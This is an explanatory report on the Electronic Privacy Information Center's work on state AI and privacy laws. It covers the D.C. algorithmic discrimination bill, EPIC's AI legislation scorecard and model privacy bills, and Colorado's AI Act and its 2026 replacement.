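# EPIC's work on state AI laws in the District of Columbia, Colorado and California

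## EPIC and the District of Columbia's algorithmic discrimination bill

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a non-profit research and advocacy group that has worked on privacy and civil liberties in Washington since 1994. One of its main concerns is automated decision systems, which are software that produces scores, rankings, classifications or recommendations for use in decisions about people. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, landlords to screen tenants, and public agencies to select benefit claims for investigation. EPIC wants laws that require organizations to test these systems, tell people about them and be accountable for the harm the systems cause. It has pressed for such laws in state legislatures and agencies, and in the Council of the District of Columbia, the District's legislature.

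EPIC works at that level because Congress has passed neither a general privacy law nor a law on discrimination by AI. As of August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act as only introduced. EPIC therefore had to rely on general consumer law. Its *Testimony on The Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act (D.C.)* (2022) describes complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about Airbnb and the hiring-software company HireVue, and to the District's attorney general about five exam-proctoring firms. In such complaints, EPIC can argue that a practice is unfair or deceptive, but it cannot force the agency to act, and general consumer law has no rule that a company must check its software for bias.

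### What the bill would have required

On December 9, 2021, the District's attorney general, Karl Racine, proposed the *Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021* (Racine, 2021), which the Council numbered B24-0558. The bill would outlaw algorithmic discrimination, which means using an automated decision system that treats people worse, or has worse effects on them, because of a protected trait such as race, sex or disability. EPIC endorsed the bill the day Racine proposed it, in *DC Attorney General Introduces Legislation to Stop Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), but Racine's office drafted it. In *AG Racine Testimony on Bill 24-558*, Racine credits several years of talks with civil rights and technology experts, federal officials and businesses, and does not name EPIC.

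An organization had to meet two conditions to come under the bill. It had to make decisions about people with an algorithm, or rely on a supplier that did so. It also had to fit one of four descriptions:

- it held personal information on more than 25,000 District residents;
- its gross receipts averaged more than $15 million a year over three years;
- it earned at least half its revenue from dealing in personal data, including data on District residents who were not its customers or employees;
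- it was a "service provider", a company that makes algorithmic decisions on behalf of somebody else.

Racine's bill set no minimum size for service providers. State laws written since then usually distinguish developers, who build or substantially modify a system, from deployers, who use it to make decisions about people. The bill's categories were slightly different. Under the later laws, a landlord who buys tenant scores is a deployer, and the screening company that computes them is often the developer. Under Racine's bill, the company is a service provider. The bill's duties would have applied to both, and the landlord would also have needed a written contract requiring the company to take measures to comply. It is less clear whether a firm that only sells software for customers to run themselves would be a service provider, because the definition depends on who performs the decision.

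The bill covered decisions based at least in significant part on a process that used machine learning, artificial intelligence "or similar techniques", even if a human gave final approval. The decision also had to concern an "important life opportunity", which meant a job, housing, education, credit, insurance or a place of public accommodation (roughly, a business or service open to the public, which Racine took to include health care). Later state laws call such decisions "consequential decisions", and each law has its own list of what counts.

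The bill's central provision was a ban on two kinds of discriminatory decisions. Eligibility decisions determine whether someone gets an opportunity and on what terms, while "information availability" decisions determine who sees the advertisement or offer. The protected traits were race, color, national origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, disability, family status and source of income. Age was not on the list, although the bill's findings mention it.

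Job advertising matters as well as eligibility, because people cannot apply for jobs they never hear of. In *Testimony on DC's Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021*, Paul, Duarte and Janardan described experiments in which the research group Upturn and academic partners bought Facebook job ads and targeted them at all users in the United States. Facebook's delivery algorithm still showed lumber-industry jobs more often to white men and janitor jobs more often to Black women.

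The bill's remaining duties were meant to expose discrimination. A company would have had to publish a notice, short enough for one printed page, explaining what personal information it used, where it got it and how it affected its decisions. The notice would have had to appear in English and in every other language with at least 500 speakers in the District. The bill would also have required the company to tell people which factors led to a refusal or other adverse decision, and to let them see the data, correct it and ask for a human to reconsider.

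The company also had to audit its systems for discrimination and carry out an impact assessment each year, and keep a record of every eligibility decision for at least five years. An impact assessment is a documented review of a system's purpose, data, performance and risks, and a new system needed one before it went into use. The company had to send the results to the attorney general in an annual report, along with the training data, methods, measures of accuracy and any complaints.

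The attorney general could investigate, subpoena documents and sue for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The bill also gave individuals a private right of action, under which they could sue for $100 to $10,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. A court could add punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Because courts often dismiss suits by plaintiffs who cannot show a concrete injury, the bill defined any violation with respect to an individual as such an injury. Companies had no right to cure, meaning they had no period in which to fix a violation and avoid the penalty.

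### A score that never uses race

The ban also covered any practice with the "effect or consequence" of discriminating, whether or not the discrimination was intentional.

A hypothetical example shows the difference this makes. A screening company scores 200 applicants for a landlord's apartments, 100 from each of two racial groups. The score uses past eviction filings, credit history and income, but not race. Sixty applicants in one group pass, and 30 in the other.

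If a rejected applicant from the second group sues for disparate treatment (intentional discrimination), she must prove that the landlord or the company set out to disadvantage people like her. But the data has no race column, and the landlord may have bought the score because it looked neutral. She will probably lose, quite possibly without ever seeing the formula.

A disparate impact test starts by comparing the two groups' results, 60 and 30. The second group passes at half the rate of the first. If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap this wide in samples of this size would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Something in the score evidently correlates with group membership, and the landlord now has to justify it. The landlord could still win, because the bill kept the exceptions in the District's Human Rights Act, which excuses an unintended discriminatory effect if the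 business can prove business necessity. The dispute would then be over whether eviction filings are needed to predict who will pay the rent.

Landlords in the District's Wards 7 and 8 repeatedly file for eviction as a first resort for collecting rent, according to Paul and colleagues, and screening companies turn those filings into high-risk ratings. A filing may therefore reflect the landlord's behavior as much as the tenant's. Deleting race from a model's inputs does not help much. *The Washington Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights and Urban Affairs Testimony* (2022) explains that a model can combine several innocent-looking facts into a close stand-in for race, even when none of them would serve as one alone.

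Such a ban is stricter than a duty of care, which only requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under a duty of care, the landlord in the example might test the score, try sensible adjustments and escape liability even if the gap stayed at 60 to 30. Diligence would not have been a defense under Racine's bill, though a proven business necessity would have been. Colorado's legislature chose a duty of care in 2024.

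### The hearing

The Council's Committee on Government Operations and Facilities held a hearing on the bill on September 22, 2022, chaired by Councilmember Robert White. Two EPIC lawyers, Ben Winters and Sara Geoghegan, testified for the bill (EPIC, 2022), and EPIC submitted written testimony on October 6. The national Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and its local counterpart, the Washington Lawyers' Committee, also endorsed the bill, and Upturn called it a positive step.

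EPIC praised the bill's broad definition of an algorithm, arguing that a tool's complexity has nothing to do with its ability to discriminate. That principle seems right, but the definition was less clear than EPIC's praise suggested. Paul and colleagues pointed out that much tenant screening simply matches names against court records. It is unclear whether a court would have considered that a technique "similar" to machine learning, but EPIC did not ask for more precise wording.

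EPIC defended liability for discriminatory effects by arguing that intent is nearly impossible to prove when trade secrets hide how a system works. It added that civil rights law already rests on discriminatory impact, citing federal statutes on housing and age bias at work, and Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money. The Supreme Court has accepted impact claims under the housing and age statutes. EPIC's claim is too strong for Title VI, however, because the Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can sue under it only over intentional discrimination. That limit arguably helps EPIC's case for a new law, though it hurts the claim that the bill would change little for business.

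EPIC also defended private suits. It said the attorney general's office was well placed to deal with harms to whole groups, but that people harmed individually should have their own remedy.

Part of EPIC's testimony drew on 14 months of research into systems used across the District government. EPIC named RentGrow, which screens tenants for public housing, and Pondera, which helps investigators look for benefits fraud. It called such systems deeply opaque and said that they encourage the collection of sensitive data. The testimony gives no figures for how many residents either system had flagged or how often it was wrong, so it is better evidence of secrecy than of discrimination. The bill also fit RentGrow better than Pondera. RentGrow scores people for housing on another body's behalf, which is close to the bill's definition of a service provider, but public benefits were not on the bill's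 list of important life opportunities, and EPIC did not ask the Council to add them.

EPIC asked for two changes to the bill. It wanted independent auditors, with enough access to do the job, to carry out the audits and impact assessments that the bill left to companies. It also wanted the Council to specify what an impact assessment must contain, and whether it was the same document as the report to the attorney general. EPIC cited HireVue as a warning. The company had said that an independent audit found its software free of bias, and EPIC accused it of overstating the findings, which it could do partly because no regulator had to receive them.

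Daniel Castro spoke against the bill for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. In *Testimony Before the DC Committee on Government Operations and Facilities*, Castro argued that discrimination is already illegal whether or not a computer is involved, so the Council should clarify and enforce existing laws. The best answer to this is in Upturn's testimony. Existing law plainly applies to employers, landlords and banks, but it is much vaguer about the vendors who sell them scores. Federal employment law, for instance, covers "employment agencies", but no guidance clarifies whether a site such as LinkedIn or ZipRecruiter is one. Vendors also insist that they do not make the final decision.

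Castro also thought it odd to require explanations for a computer's decisions but not for a human manager's. If people deserve to know why they were turned down, he said, the rule should cover every decision. Supporters had a partial reply, which was that a test used by many employers can shut a person out of more workplaces than one prejudiced manager can. Paul and colleagues had applied for 15 entry-level jobs in the District and found that large employers relied on standardized personality tests.

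His warning that a private right of action would "open a floodgate" of lawsuits is harder to dismiss. He pointed to the cost of the Illinois law on biometric data, and the amounts set in the D.C. bill partly support him. If a company failed to send its notice to 1,000 applicants and a court treated each failure as one violation, the award would be between $100,000 and $10 million, even if nobody had lost a home or a job. The Council could have allowed private suits for discrimination and left defective notices to the attorney general, but neither side proposed that.

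Business groups worried most about how many companies the bill would cover. Sayin (2022), speaking for the D.C. Policy Center, a local think tank, said in *Testimony on the Stop Discrimination with Algorithms Act of 2021* that more than 1,000 establishments in the District had receipts above $15 million. She expected that restaurants, hotels and construction firms would have to file reports on algorithms that had nothing to do with their trade. Her count is an upper limit, because a company of that size was covered only if it also used an algorithm for one of the listed decisions. Her example of an online retailer that hires sales clerks through a third-party screening tool was stronger, because that retailer would have had to give notices and run audits. Racine answered that most small businesses would not be covered, that some companies already audited their algorithms, and that a firm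 could reuse a report it had filed with another government.

Sayin also objected that the attorney general would be both regulator and prosecutor, and that the penalties would go into a litigation fund controlled by the same office. The objection about the dual role is overstated, since the office would have had to win its penalties in court, but control of the fund would have given it a real incentive to sue.

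The Washington Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Urban Affairs wanted the bill to pass but shared her complaint that it never said how to identify discrimination. The committee noted that the text did not specify what analysis would be good enough or who should perform it. In the committee's own cases, an experienced statistician normally does that work. The committee asked for regulations on audits. It also asked for a public register of the companies covered by the bill, because otherwise nobody outside the attorney general's office would know which companies had filed reports.

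Paul and colleagues wanted part of the audit results made public and asked the Council to address the government's own algorithms, in this bill or another. They also pointed out that a company cannot compare approval rates by race unless it knows or guesses each applicant's race, and that many companies don't have this data. Upturn proposed letting companies collect it, store it separately and use it only for testing. *B24-558, the “Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021”* (2022), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another Washington advocacy group, backed the bill's ban, notices, audits and reports without seeking particular amendments.

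### What became of the bill

The committee never voted on the bill. On November 17, 2022, the chairman announced that too little time was left in the Council's two-year period. White (2022), in *Councilmember Robert White Shares Path Forward for Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act*, accepted that algorithms perpetuate discrimination, but wanted a bill that would not disrupt their "central and often positive role" in the economy. He promised to move the bill forward in the first quarter of 2023. The DC Chamber of Commerce had been recruiting businesses to "fix or defeat" it, and objected to liability without intent, among other things. It is not clear from White's statement, which mentions both business leaders and civil rights advocates, whether the Chamber's campaign influenced him.

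White introduced a new version, B25-0114, on February 2, 2023, a month after Racine left office. The text also names four other members: Anita Bonds, Janeese Lewis George, Charles Allen and Zachary Parker. The Council of the District of Columbia's *Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2023* (2023) has the same thresholds, duties and penalties as the 2021 bill. It does not provide for independent auditors, describe the impact assessment more fully or create a public register. One of the few visible changes is a drafting error that garbles the exemption for affirmative action plans.

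The Council referred the new bill to two committees, neither of which had held the hearing. The last entry on FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2023* (2023), is a routine notice published on February 10, 2023. BillTrack50 (2023), another legislative tracker, lists the bill as dead on December 31, 2024.

The next Council period began on January 2, 2025 and ends on January 2, 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses, according to *Council Kicks off Legislative Prime Time as Year-end Deadline Looms* (Gibson, 2026) on the Council's website. A third version of the bill may never have existed. Ungovr's *District of Columbia* (2026), an online guide to AI law, mentions one "targeted for" this period but gives no bill number, though it gives numbers for the other two. Nearly all Council bills need two votes, and the last scheduled meeting for a first vote had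 passed by December 4, 2026. *Packed Agenda Keeps Productive Council Burning the Midnight Oil* (Gibson, 2026) lists many of the measures that got a first vote, and none is an algorithmic discrimination bill. The list is incomplete, but passage in this period now looks very unlikely.

A narrower bill against surveillance pricing, B26-0667, was in committee in mid-2026. District residents still depend on general law for protection in hiring, housing and lending. *District of Columbia AI Note* (Shah, 2026) lists the Human Rights Act and the consumer protection statute as the laws that apply to conduct involving AI. EPIC was already using consumer protection law before Racine proposed his bill.

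## EPIC's scorecard for AI bills and its model privacy bills

In June 2024 EPIC published *AI Legislation Scorecard*, a checklist for judging AI bills by Kara Williams, then a law fellow at EPIC. Legislators in at least 40 states had introduced hundreds of AI bills that session, ranging from broad frameworks to bills that only set up a task force. *AI Legislation Scorecard* lists what EPIC thinks a strong bill must contain, including many of the demands that EPIC had supported in the District's bill and several new ones. EPIC also writes model bills that legislators in different states can introduce. Two of these are general privacy bills, because automated decision systems depend on personal data and EPIC wants companies to collect less of it.

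### What the scorecard asks for

The scorecard has ten headings: strong definitions, baseline requirements, a ban on algorithmic discrimination, bans on particularly harmful uses, data minimization, transparency and accountability, data security, a ban on unfair practices, individual rights, and enforcement and rulemaking.

Some AI bills apply only when software is the "sole" or "controlling" factor in a decision. If an employer's software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the employer could say that the recruiter made the decision, and such a bill would not protect the 480 people whose applications nobody read. Williams wants bills to cover every consequential use of a system, however much weight the company gives its output.

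However, her definition of a consequential use is very broad. It covers any use that could meaningfully affect a person's well-being, including their reputation. A website that ranks restaurants could affect a chef's reputation, and it seems excessive to make the site pay for the same yearly audit as a company that scores tenants.

Williams also wants to ban algorithmic discrimination outright, whether in treatment or effect, and writes that a duty of care "alone is not sufficient". Her ban looks stricter than the District's because the scorecard includes no business necessity defense.

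The longest heading covers testing. Independent auditors would examine each system at least once a year, and again after any material change to the system, its data or its setting. Companies would keep the results for at least five years, send them to the enforcement agency without being asked, and publish a plain-language summary.

If an assessment found signs of bias, the deployer would have to stop using the system until it had dealt with the problem, and abandon it if it could not. A landlord whose tenant score passed 60 people in one group and 30 in another would probably have to put the score aside before any court had ruled on it. Williams does not say how large a gap counts as a sign of bias. A legislature would need to set a threshold, because small gaps turn up by chance in almost any sample.

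People would also have a right to opt out of the system and have a human decide instead, without losing the opportunity or ending up worse off. Anyone who went through the system could get an explanation specific enough to reveal wrong or missing data, then ask for a correction and a human review. Williams would ban "unexplainable" systems from consequential decisions, but she does not say how much of an explanation is enough. On a strict reading, the ban would rule out many neural networks.

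For enforcement, she wants a private right of action with statutory damages, which are set by law so that plaintiffs don't have to prove a financial loss. The attorney general could also sue, and could seek the deletion of an algorithm that a company built with unauthorized data. Companies would have a right to cure only the violations they found through their own testing. That seems a sensible compromise, since it gives them a reason to test.

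EPIC's *AI Legislation Scorecard* has no points or weights, so a reader can use it to find the gaps in a bill but not to rank two bills with different gaps. Its web page has a recording of the launch webinar but no scores of particular bills. EPIC instead makes the scorecard's demands in briefings and testimony.

### Briefings and testimony

EPIC posts dated updates on state bills on its website, and Williams invites readers to send her bills for review. *EPIC Presents to Lawmakers on State AI Legislation* (EPIC, 2025) describes a briefing she gave that January to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan group of more than 200 state lawmakers. The organizers had asked for EPIC's views on bills then pending in Connecticut and Texas. Williams urged the lawmakers to ban algorithmic discrimination, write broad definitions without loopholes and allow private suits.

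She made similar points a month later in testimony supporting Connecticut's S.B. 2. According to *EPIC Testifies in Support of Connecticut Bill on Algorithmic Discrimination* (EPIC, 2025), EPIC wanted to replace the bill's duty of care with a ban, allow private lawsuits, tighten two definitions that might let companies decide for themselves that the bill did not cover them, and remove an exception to the right to appeal.

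The next day EPIC submitted testimony opposing such an exception in a Maryland bill, H.B. 1331. The bill gave people a right to appeal an adverse decision, but let the company refuse if an appeal would be against the person's "best interests". EPIC (2025) objected that people can judge their own interests and can choose not to appeal if they think it unwise. It also opposed a "rebuttable presumption" that protected companies from liability for discrimination if they had met the bill's other requirements. EPIC argued that those requirements were mostly paperwork, and that the attorney general would have to overcome the presumption as well as prove the violation.

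EPIC asked Maryland to cover insurance and essential government benefits, and to include the cost and terms of a service as well as outright refusals. But its proposed definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "differential treatment", although EPIC calls for "treatment or effect" in its scorecard. An applicant rejected because of a score that never uses race might struggle to show differential treatment, so EPIC missed a chance to close one of the largest gaps.

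Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found in *The State of State AI 2025* that legislators had already moved from broad bills of this kind toward narrower bills about transparency. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup lobbying group Engine, describes the same shift a year later, when lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills.

EPIC had found the District's bill vague about what a good impact assessment looks like, and it tried to be more specific in its own work. *Assessing the Assessments*, published in June 2025 after a two-year project, lays out the elements of an ideal assessment and comments on the rules that California's privacy agency was then writing. EPIC mainly worries that companies will treat assessments as an internal formality if nobody outside can read them.

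### Grading the states' privacy laws

EPIC does grade general privacy laws, which cover all personal data. *The State of Privacy*, which EPIC and the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published in January 2025, grades the 19 such laws that states had passed by the end of 2024. The basic scale totals 100 points, before bonuses and deductions. Allowing private suits is worth 14 points, limiting data collection 14, and limiting the reuse and sharing of data 12, so a law that does none of these loses 40 points.

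No state got an A. California received a B+ and Maryland a B-, followed by Colorado (C+), New Jersey (C), and Minnesota, Oregon and Delaware (C-). Connecticut, New Hampshire and Montana got Ds. The report lists nine Fs: Rhode Island, Texas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Indiana, Virginia, Utah, Tennessee and Iowa. EPIC's press release, *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025), says there were eight.

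The letter grades are generous, since Maryland got a B- with barely half the points. They mostly measure how close each statute comes to the one EPIC wants, rather than how well the state enforces it. California, for instance, got 10 of its 69 points as a bonus for having an independent privacy agency.

A ban on discriminatory uses of data is worth only five points, and a state gets none if it bans only discrimination that is already illegal. EPIC and U.S. PIRG defend this by claiming that existing civil rights laws "do not apply to disparate impact". In 2022, EPIC more accurately told the D.C. Council the opposite.

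The first edition, EPIC's *State Laws are Failing to Protect Privacy* (2024), covered 14 states. There does not seem to be a third edition, as EPIC's *U.S. State Privacy Laws* page still cited the 2025 grades in August 2026. Those grades leave out Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont, which brought the total to 23 states in 2026, according to Jones's *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (2026).

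### How data minimization works

Data minimization limits the collection and use of personal data to what a stated purpose requires. Most state privacy laws have a similar-sounding rule, but they let a company collect whatever is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, and the company chooses those purposes. Privacy lawyers call this approach "notice and choice" or "notice and consent".

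A shopping app might ask for a customer's location to show nearby stores. The company keeps a year of her movements and later uses them to train a credit-scoring model. Under notice and choice, it can make this a disclosed purpose by writing "developing financial products" into its privacy policy. If the law treats precise location as sensitive, the company will also need her consent, which she may give on a sign-up screen without thinking about loans.

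Under the scorecard's rule, the company would have to pass three tests before reusing the data. First, the use must be necessary and proportionate for developing, training or maintaining a specific product or service. The company might pass this test, because a credit score is a specific product and the test does not require the customer to have wanted it. Second, the customer must give "affirmative express consent", which means a clear yes to a separate request about this use. Agreeing to the app's general terms would not count. Third, the use must be compatible with the context in which the company collected the data. The company would probably fail this test even if the customer had consented, because finding a shop has little to do with judging whether someone will repay a loan.

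Even if the training were lawful, the company would have to delete the source data when the training ended or within two years, whichever came first.

EPIC thinks such limits also reduce discrimination. A year of location data shows where a person sleeps, shops and worships. In a segregated city, a model could use this data as a stand-in for race, much as a tenant score can use eviction filings. EPIC and U.S. PIRG say that data brokers label people as "financially challenged" or "working-class mom", and that brokers' profiles are used in algorithms that set interest rates or deny people jobs and housing. A lender that never receives the location data or the labels cannot use them.

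The argument is sound but incomplete. A lender needs some data, such as income and credit history, that can also correlate with race, so minimization cannot replace a ban on discriminatory effects. It can even make such a ban harder to enforce. The scorecard's minimization rule has no exception for testing, so a company might be unable to collect the data on race that an audit needs. An auditor who wanted to re-examine the training data in a model's third year would also find that the company had deleted it. Upturn's proposal in the District for a separate store of data used only for testing could solve both problems if the store also included training data.

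### Two model privacy bills

EPIC proposed its first model privacy bill, the State Data Privacy and Protection Act, in early 2023. It took the text from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill that a House committee approved 53 to 2 in 2022 but Congress never passed. Legislators introduced versions in several states, but EPIC's *The State Data Privacy Act* (2024) explains that many of these legislators told EPIC they would rather strengthen an existing state law than adopt a new framework.

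EPIC and Consumer Reports therefore released a second model, the State Data Privacy Act, in September 2024. They based it on Connecticut's privacy law, even though EPIC considered that law far too weak, because industry lobbyists kept recommending it to other states. In April 2025 they revised the model's test for when a company should know that a user is a minor.

The new model would let a company collect and use personal data only when "reasonably necessary" to provide a service the person asked for, which is stricter than the scorecard's first test. The shopping app's customer asked for nearby stores, so the company could not train a credit score on her movements. EPIC's *The State Data Privacy Act* page also lists the concessions to business. A retailer could advertise to its own customers using most of the data it had properly collected, and could show them ads on other sites for shoes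 they had looked at, unless they opted out. But nobody could track people across sites to build advertising profiles.

Maryland passed its law in 2024, before the second model came out. EPIC says that it contains key provisions from the first one, including data minimization. The rest of the text resembles Connecticut's law, and the sponsor, Sara Love, gave the credit to colleagues who had grown tired of industry lobbying. EPIC's influence on the result is hard to separate from theirs. Vermont's law of 2026 shows how much can depend on a few words about purpose:

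| | State Data Privacy Act (model) | Maryland, 2024 | Vermont, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Only what a requested service reasonably needs | Only what a requested product or service reasonably needs | Only what the company's disclosed purposes reasonably need |
| Using data | Same limit | The limit does not extend to use | Consent for a new purpose that is neither necessary to nor compatible with the disclosed ones |
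| Selling sensitive data | Banned | Banned | Allowed with consent |
| Private suits | Yes, except against small businesses | No | No |

In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill with Maryland-style data minimization, a ban on selling sensitive data and a limited private right of action. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, and the Senate fell a few votes short of overriding the veto. On June 16, 2026, Scott signed a much weaker bill, S.71, which takes effect in 2028. Business groups had pushed for a law that matched those of neighboring states, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026).

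EPIC and Consumer Reports urged Vermont legislators to vote "no" on the data privacy bill that the governor later signed. EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026) criticizes the law for largely following those of other states. *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies privacy law, ranks the law among the broadest in the country.

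Both descriptions are fair. The law covers unusually small companies, and requires an impact assessment when a company profiles people to make important decisions about them. People can question the result of such an automated decision where feasible, learn the reason for it and see the data. If the decision concerned housing, they can also correct the data and have the company decide again. These provisions are close to EPIC's demands on AI, and Vermonters would have had none of them if legislators had followed its advice and then failed to agree on something better. But the minimization rule is the kind that EPIC has criticized for years, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. The legislature said it would consider private suits if the attorney general's office did not get enough money for enforcement.

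A Maine bill with strict data minimization rules passed the House in 2024 but narrowly failed in the Senate, after a committee had removed its private right of action. A Massachusetts committee endorsed a bill based on the federal text the same year. Neither state is among the 23 with a general privacy law.

In 2025, Connecticut amended its privacy law, which EPIC had tried to rewrite. The changes gave people a right to contest some automated decisions and required impact assessments for profiling. Vermont copied both provisions. Connecticut also added the words "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its limit on data collection, but the limit still depends on the purposes a company discloses. The state amended the law again in 2026 without adopting Maryland's rule.

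EPIC used the same method for chatbots in December 2025, when it released the People-First Chatbot Bill with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The bill treats chatbots as products and holds companies responsible for the harm their chatbots cause, according to EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* page. By July 2026, legislators had introduced the bill in seven states and a version of it in Congress, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026).

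### The argument with industry

Technology companies object most often to inconsistency between states. Jones quotes Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, who says overlapping laws raise costs and hinder innovation. Stokes wants a national framework instead. ITIF (2026), the think tank whose data policy center opposed the District's bill, calls the patchwork of state laws "unworkable in the long term".

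EPIC replies that its model keeps Connecticut's familiar text and borrows the rest from existing laws where it can. That helps with definitions and procedures, but a national company would still need different data practices in a state that adopted the model, or would have to follow the stricter rule everywhere. However, inconsistency is a reason to make state laws uniform, and they could be both uniform and strong if every state copied Maryland's.

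EPIC and U.S. PIRG add that industry wrote the standard it now wants everyone to follow. They report that an Amazon lobbyist gave the sponsor of Virginia's bill its text, and that at least six other states passed versions of it. This is a good reason to read the text with suspicion, but EPIC also gives legislators ready-made bills, and both kinds should be judged on their contents.

The case against strict minimization itself is stronger. Companies often discover a valuable use for data after collecting it, and a rule based on what the customer originally asked for can block that use. EPIC's model bill permits a list of background uses, such as fraud prevention and legal defense, and lets companies develop new products with de-identified data. That will often be enough, but it works less well for data such as location, because a trail that leads to the same house every night and the same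 office every morning identifies a person even without a name.

Business groups and privacy advocates disagree about allowing private suits, and both cite Illinois, whose biometric privacy law permits them. Business groups point to the cost of the litigation, while EPIC and U.S. PIRG point to Clearview AI, which agreed to stop selling its face-recognition database to private companies after a suit under that law. *A New Model for State Privacy Legislation* (Fitzgerald and Schwartz, 2025), written for EPIC and Consumer Reports, argues that attorneys general lack the staff to enforce privacy laws alone and had brought only a handful of public cases under state privacy laws.

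The model bill exempts small businesses from private suits. This protects a corner shop, but a medium-sized retailer would still worry about a large award for a minor violation. Capping damages for violations that cause little harm would address that worry more directly.

Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing a national law, though EPIC would want states to remain free to go further. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reported in September that experts did not expect one that year.

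## The Colorado AI Act and its replacement

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions about people. The Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) would have required companies to look for discrimination in their own systems, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which mainly requires companies to tell people about the systems and let them question the results. EPIC tried to strengthen the original act, then to save part of it, and is now pressing the attorney general to write strong rules under the new law.

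### How the 2024 act worked

The act applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. Consequential decisions were those about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. *SB 189*, Rice's comparison of the two laws, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a substantial factor as something an AI system generated that helped to make the decision and could change its outcome. A tenant score would have counted even if a property manager made the final decision.

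Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A developer also had to give its customers documentation of the system's training data, limits and possible biases, and publish a summary of its high-risk systems. A deployer had to maintain a risk management policy and complete an impact assessment every year. Both had to tell the attorney general if they discovered that a system had caused discrimination.

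A company that met these obligations gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. It could also defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed a violation and followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk. Deployers with 50 or fewer full-time employees were exempt from some duties if they met certain conditions.

A company had to notify people before using such a system on them. After an adverse decision, it had to give the principal reason, explain how much the system had contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. The person could correct wrong data and appeal to a human if that was technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

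The Business Software Alliance, or BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, praised the bill's impact assessments and its lack of a private right of action. It wanted the bill to cover only decisions to provide or deny something, not decisions about cost or terms. It also wanted to remove the duty to report discrimination, arguing that one customer's misuse of a product is little evidence of misuse by another. The legislature kept both the coverage of cost and terms and the duty to report.

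CDT told the same committee that industry had done far more than consumer groups to shape the Connecticut bill on which Colorado's was based. It said key parts of the Colorado bill matched Workday's model bill almost word for word. CDT also warned that a vendor could escape the draft law by adding a disclaimer that its product only assisted human judgment. It asked for a test based on whether a system could alter the outcome, and the final act included one.

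### What EPIC and the attorney general wanted changed

On December 10, 2024, EPIC and 12 other groups published an open letter urging Colorado's lawmakers to keep the act's broad definitions, notices, impact assessments, explanations and appeals (Consumer Federation of America, 2024). The signers included the state's ACLU and AFL-CIO, a Teamsters local and Consumer Reports.

According to EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state's AI Act* (2024), the groups also wanted to replace the duty of care with a complete ban on selling or using discriminatory systems, the approach that the District's bill had taken. In their letter, they called for private suits and for enforcement by local district attorneys. They also asked lawmakers to remove "overbroad" presumptions and defenses, and to make companies test whether a system measures what it is supposed to measure.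 Such testing matters because a hiring test can treat every group equally and still be useless at predicting who will do the job well.

Governor Jared Polis had signed the act with reservations about its effect on innovation. He, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, then promised to revise it. By May 2025 Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, was calling it a "problematic law" and asking for a one-year delay. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) argued that AI is now hard to separate from ordinary software, so the act would burden many organizations that merely use AI. He suggested requiring deployers only to disclose their use of AI, while developers carried out any impact assessments. He also wanted to exempt start-ups, and warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement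 challenge" for his office.

Weiser was right that a small landlord cannot audit a statistical model, but a developer cannot fully audit one alone either. BSA had pointed out a year earlier that the deployer is usually the one that knows how a system performs in use and what complaints it attracts. A tenant score might treat racial groups similarly in a national sample but very differently in one part of Denver. The developer could test for such differences if landlords had to send it their results, but Weiser did not propose that requirement.

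### From amendment to replacement

The attempt to amend the act in the regular 2025 session failed. Polis called a special session that August, partly to reconsider the act, and EPIC testified on two bills. Kara Williams supported Rodriguez's SB 25B-004, the AI Sunshine Act, which reduced the law to the rights to know about a system, to get an explanation, and to see and correct the data. Her colleague Calli Schroeder opposed HB 25B-1008, which would have repealed the act. EPIC (2025) objected that this bill only restated existing law, which already barred companies from discriminating with AI or lying to customers about using it.

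EPIC was therefore supporting a bill much weaker than the act it had called too weak eight months earlier. That was a reasonable choice when the alternative was repeal, but it meant giving up the provisions most likely to reveal a pattern of discrimination. The Consumer Technology Association still objected to the weaker bill. It said companies probably could not comply with the requirement to disclose the 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced a decision, and it asked for a delay until 2027.

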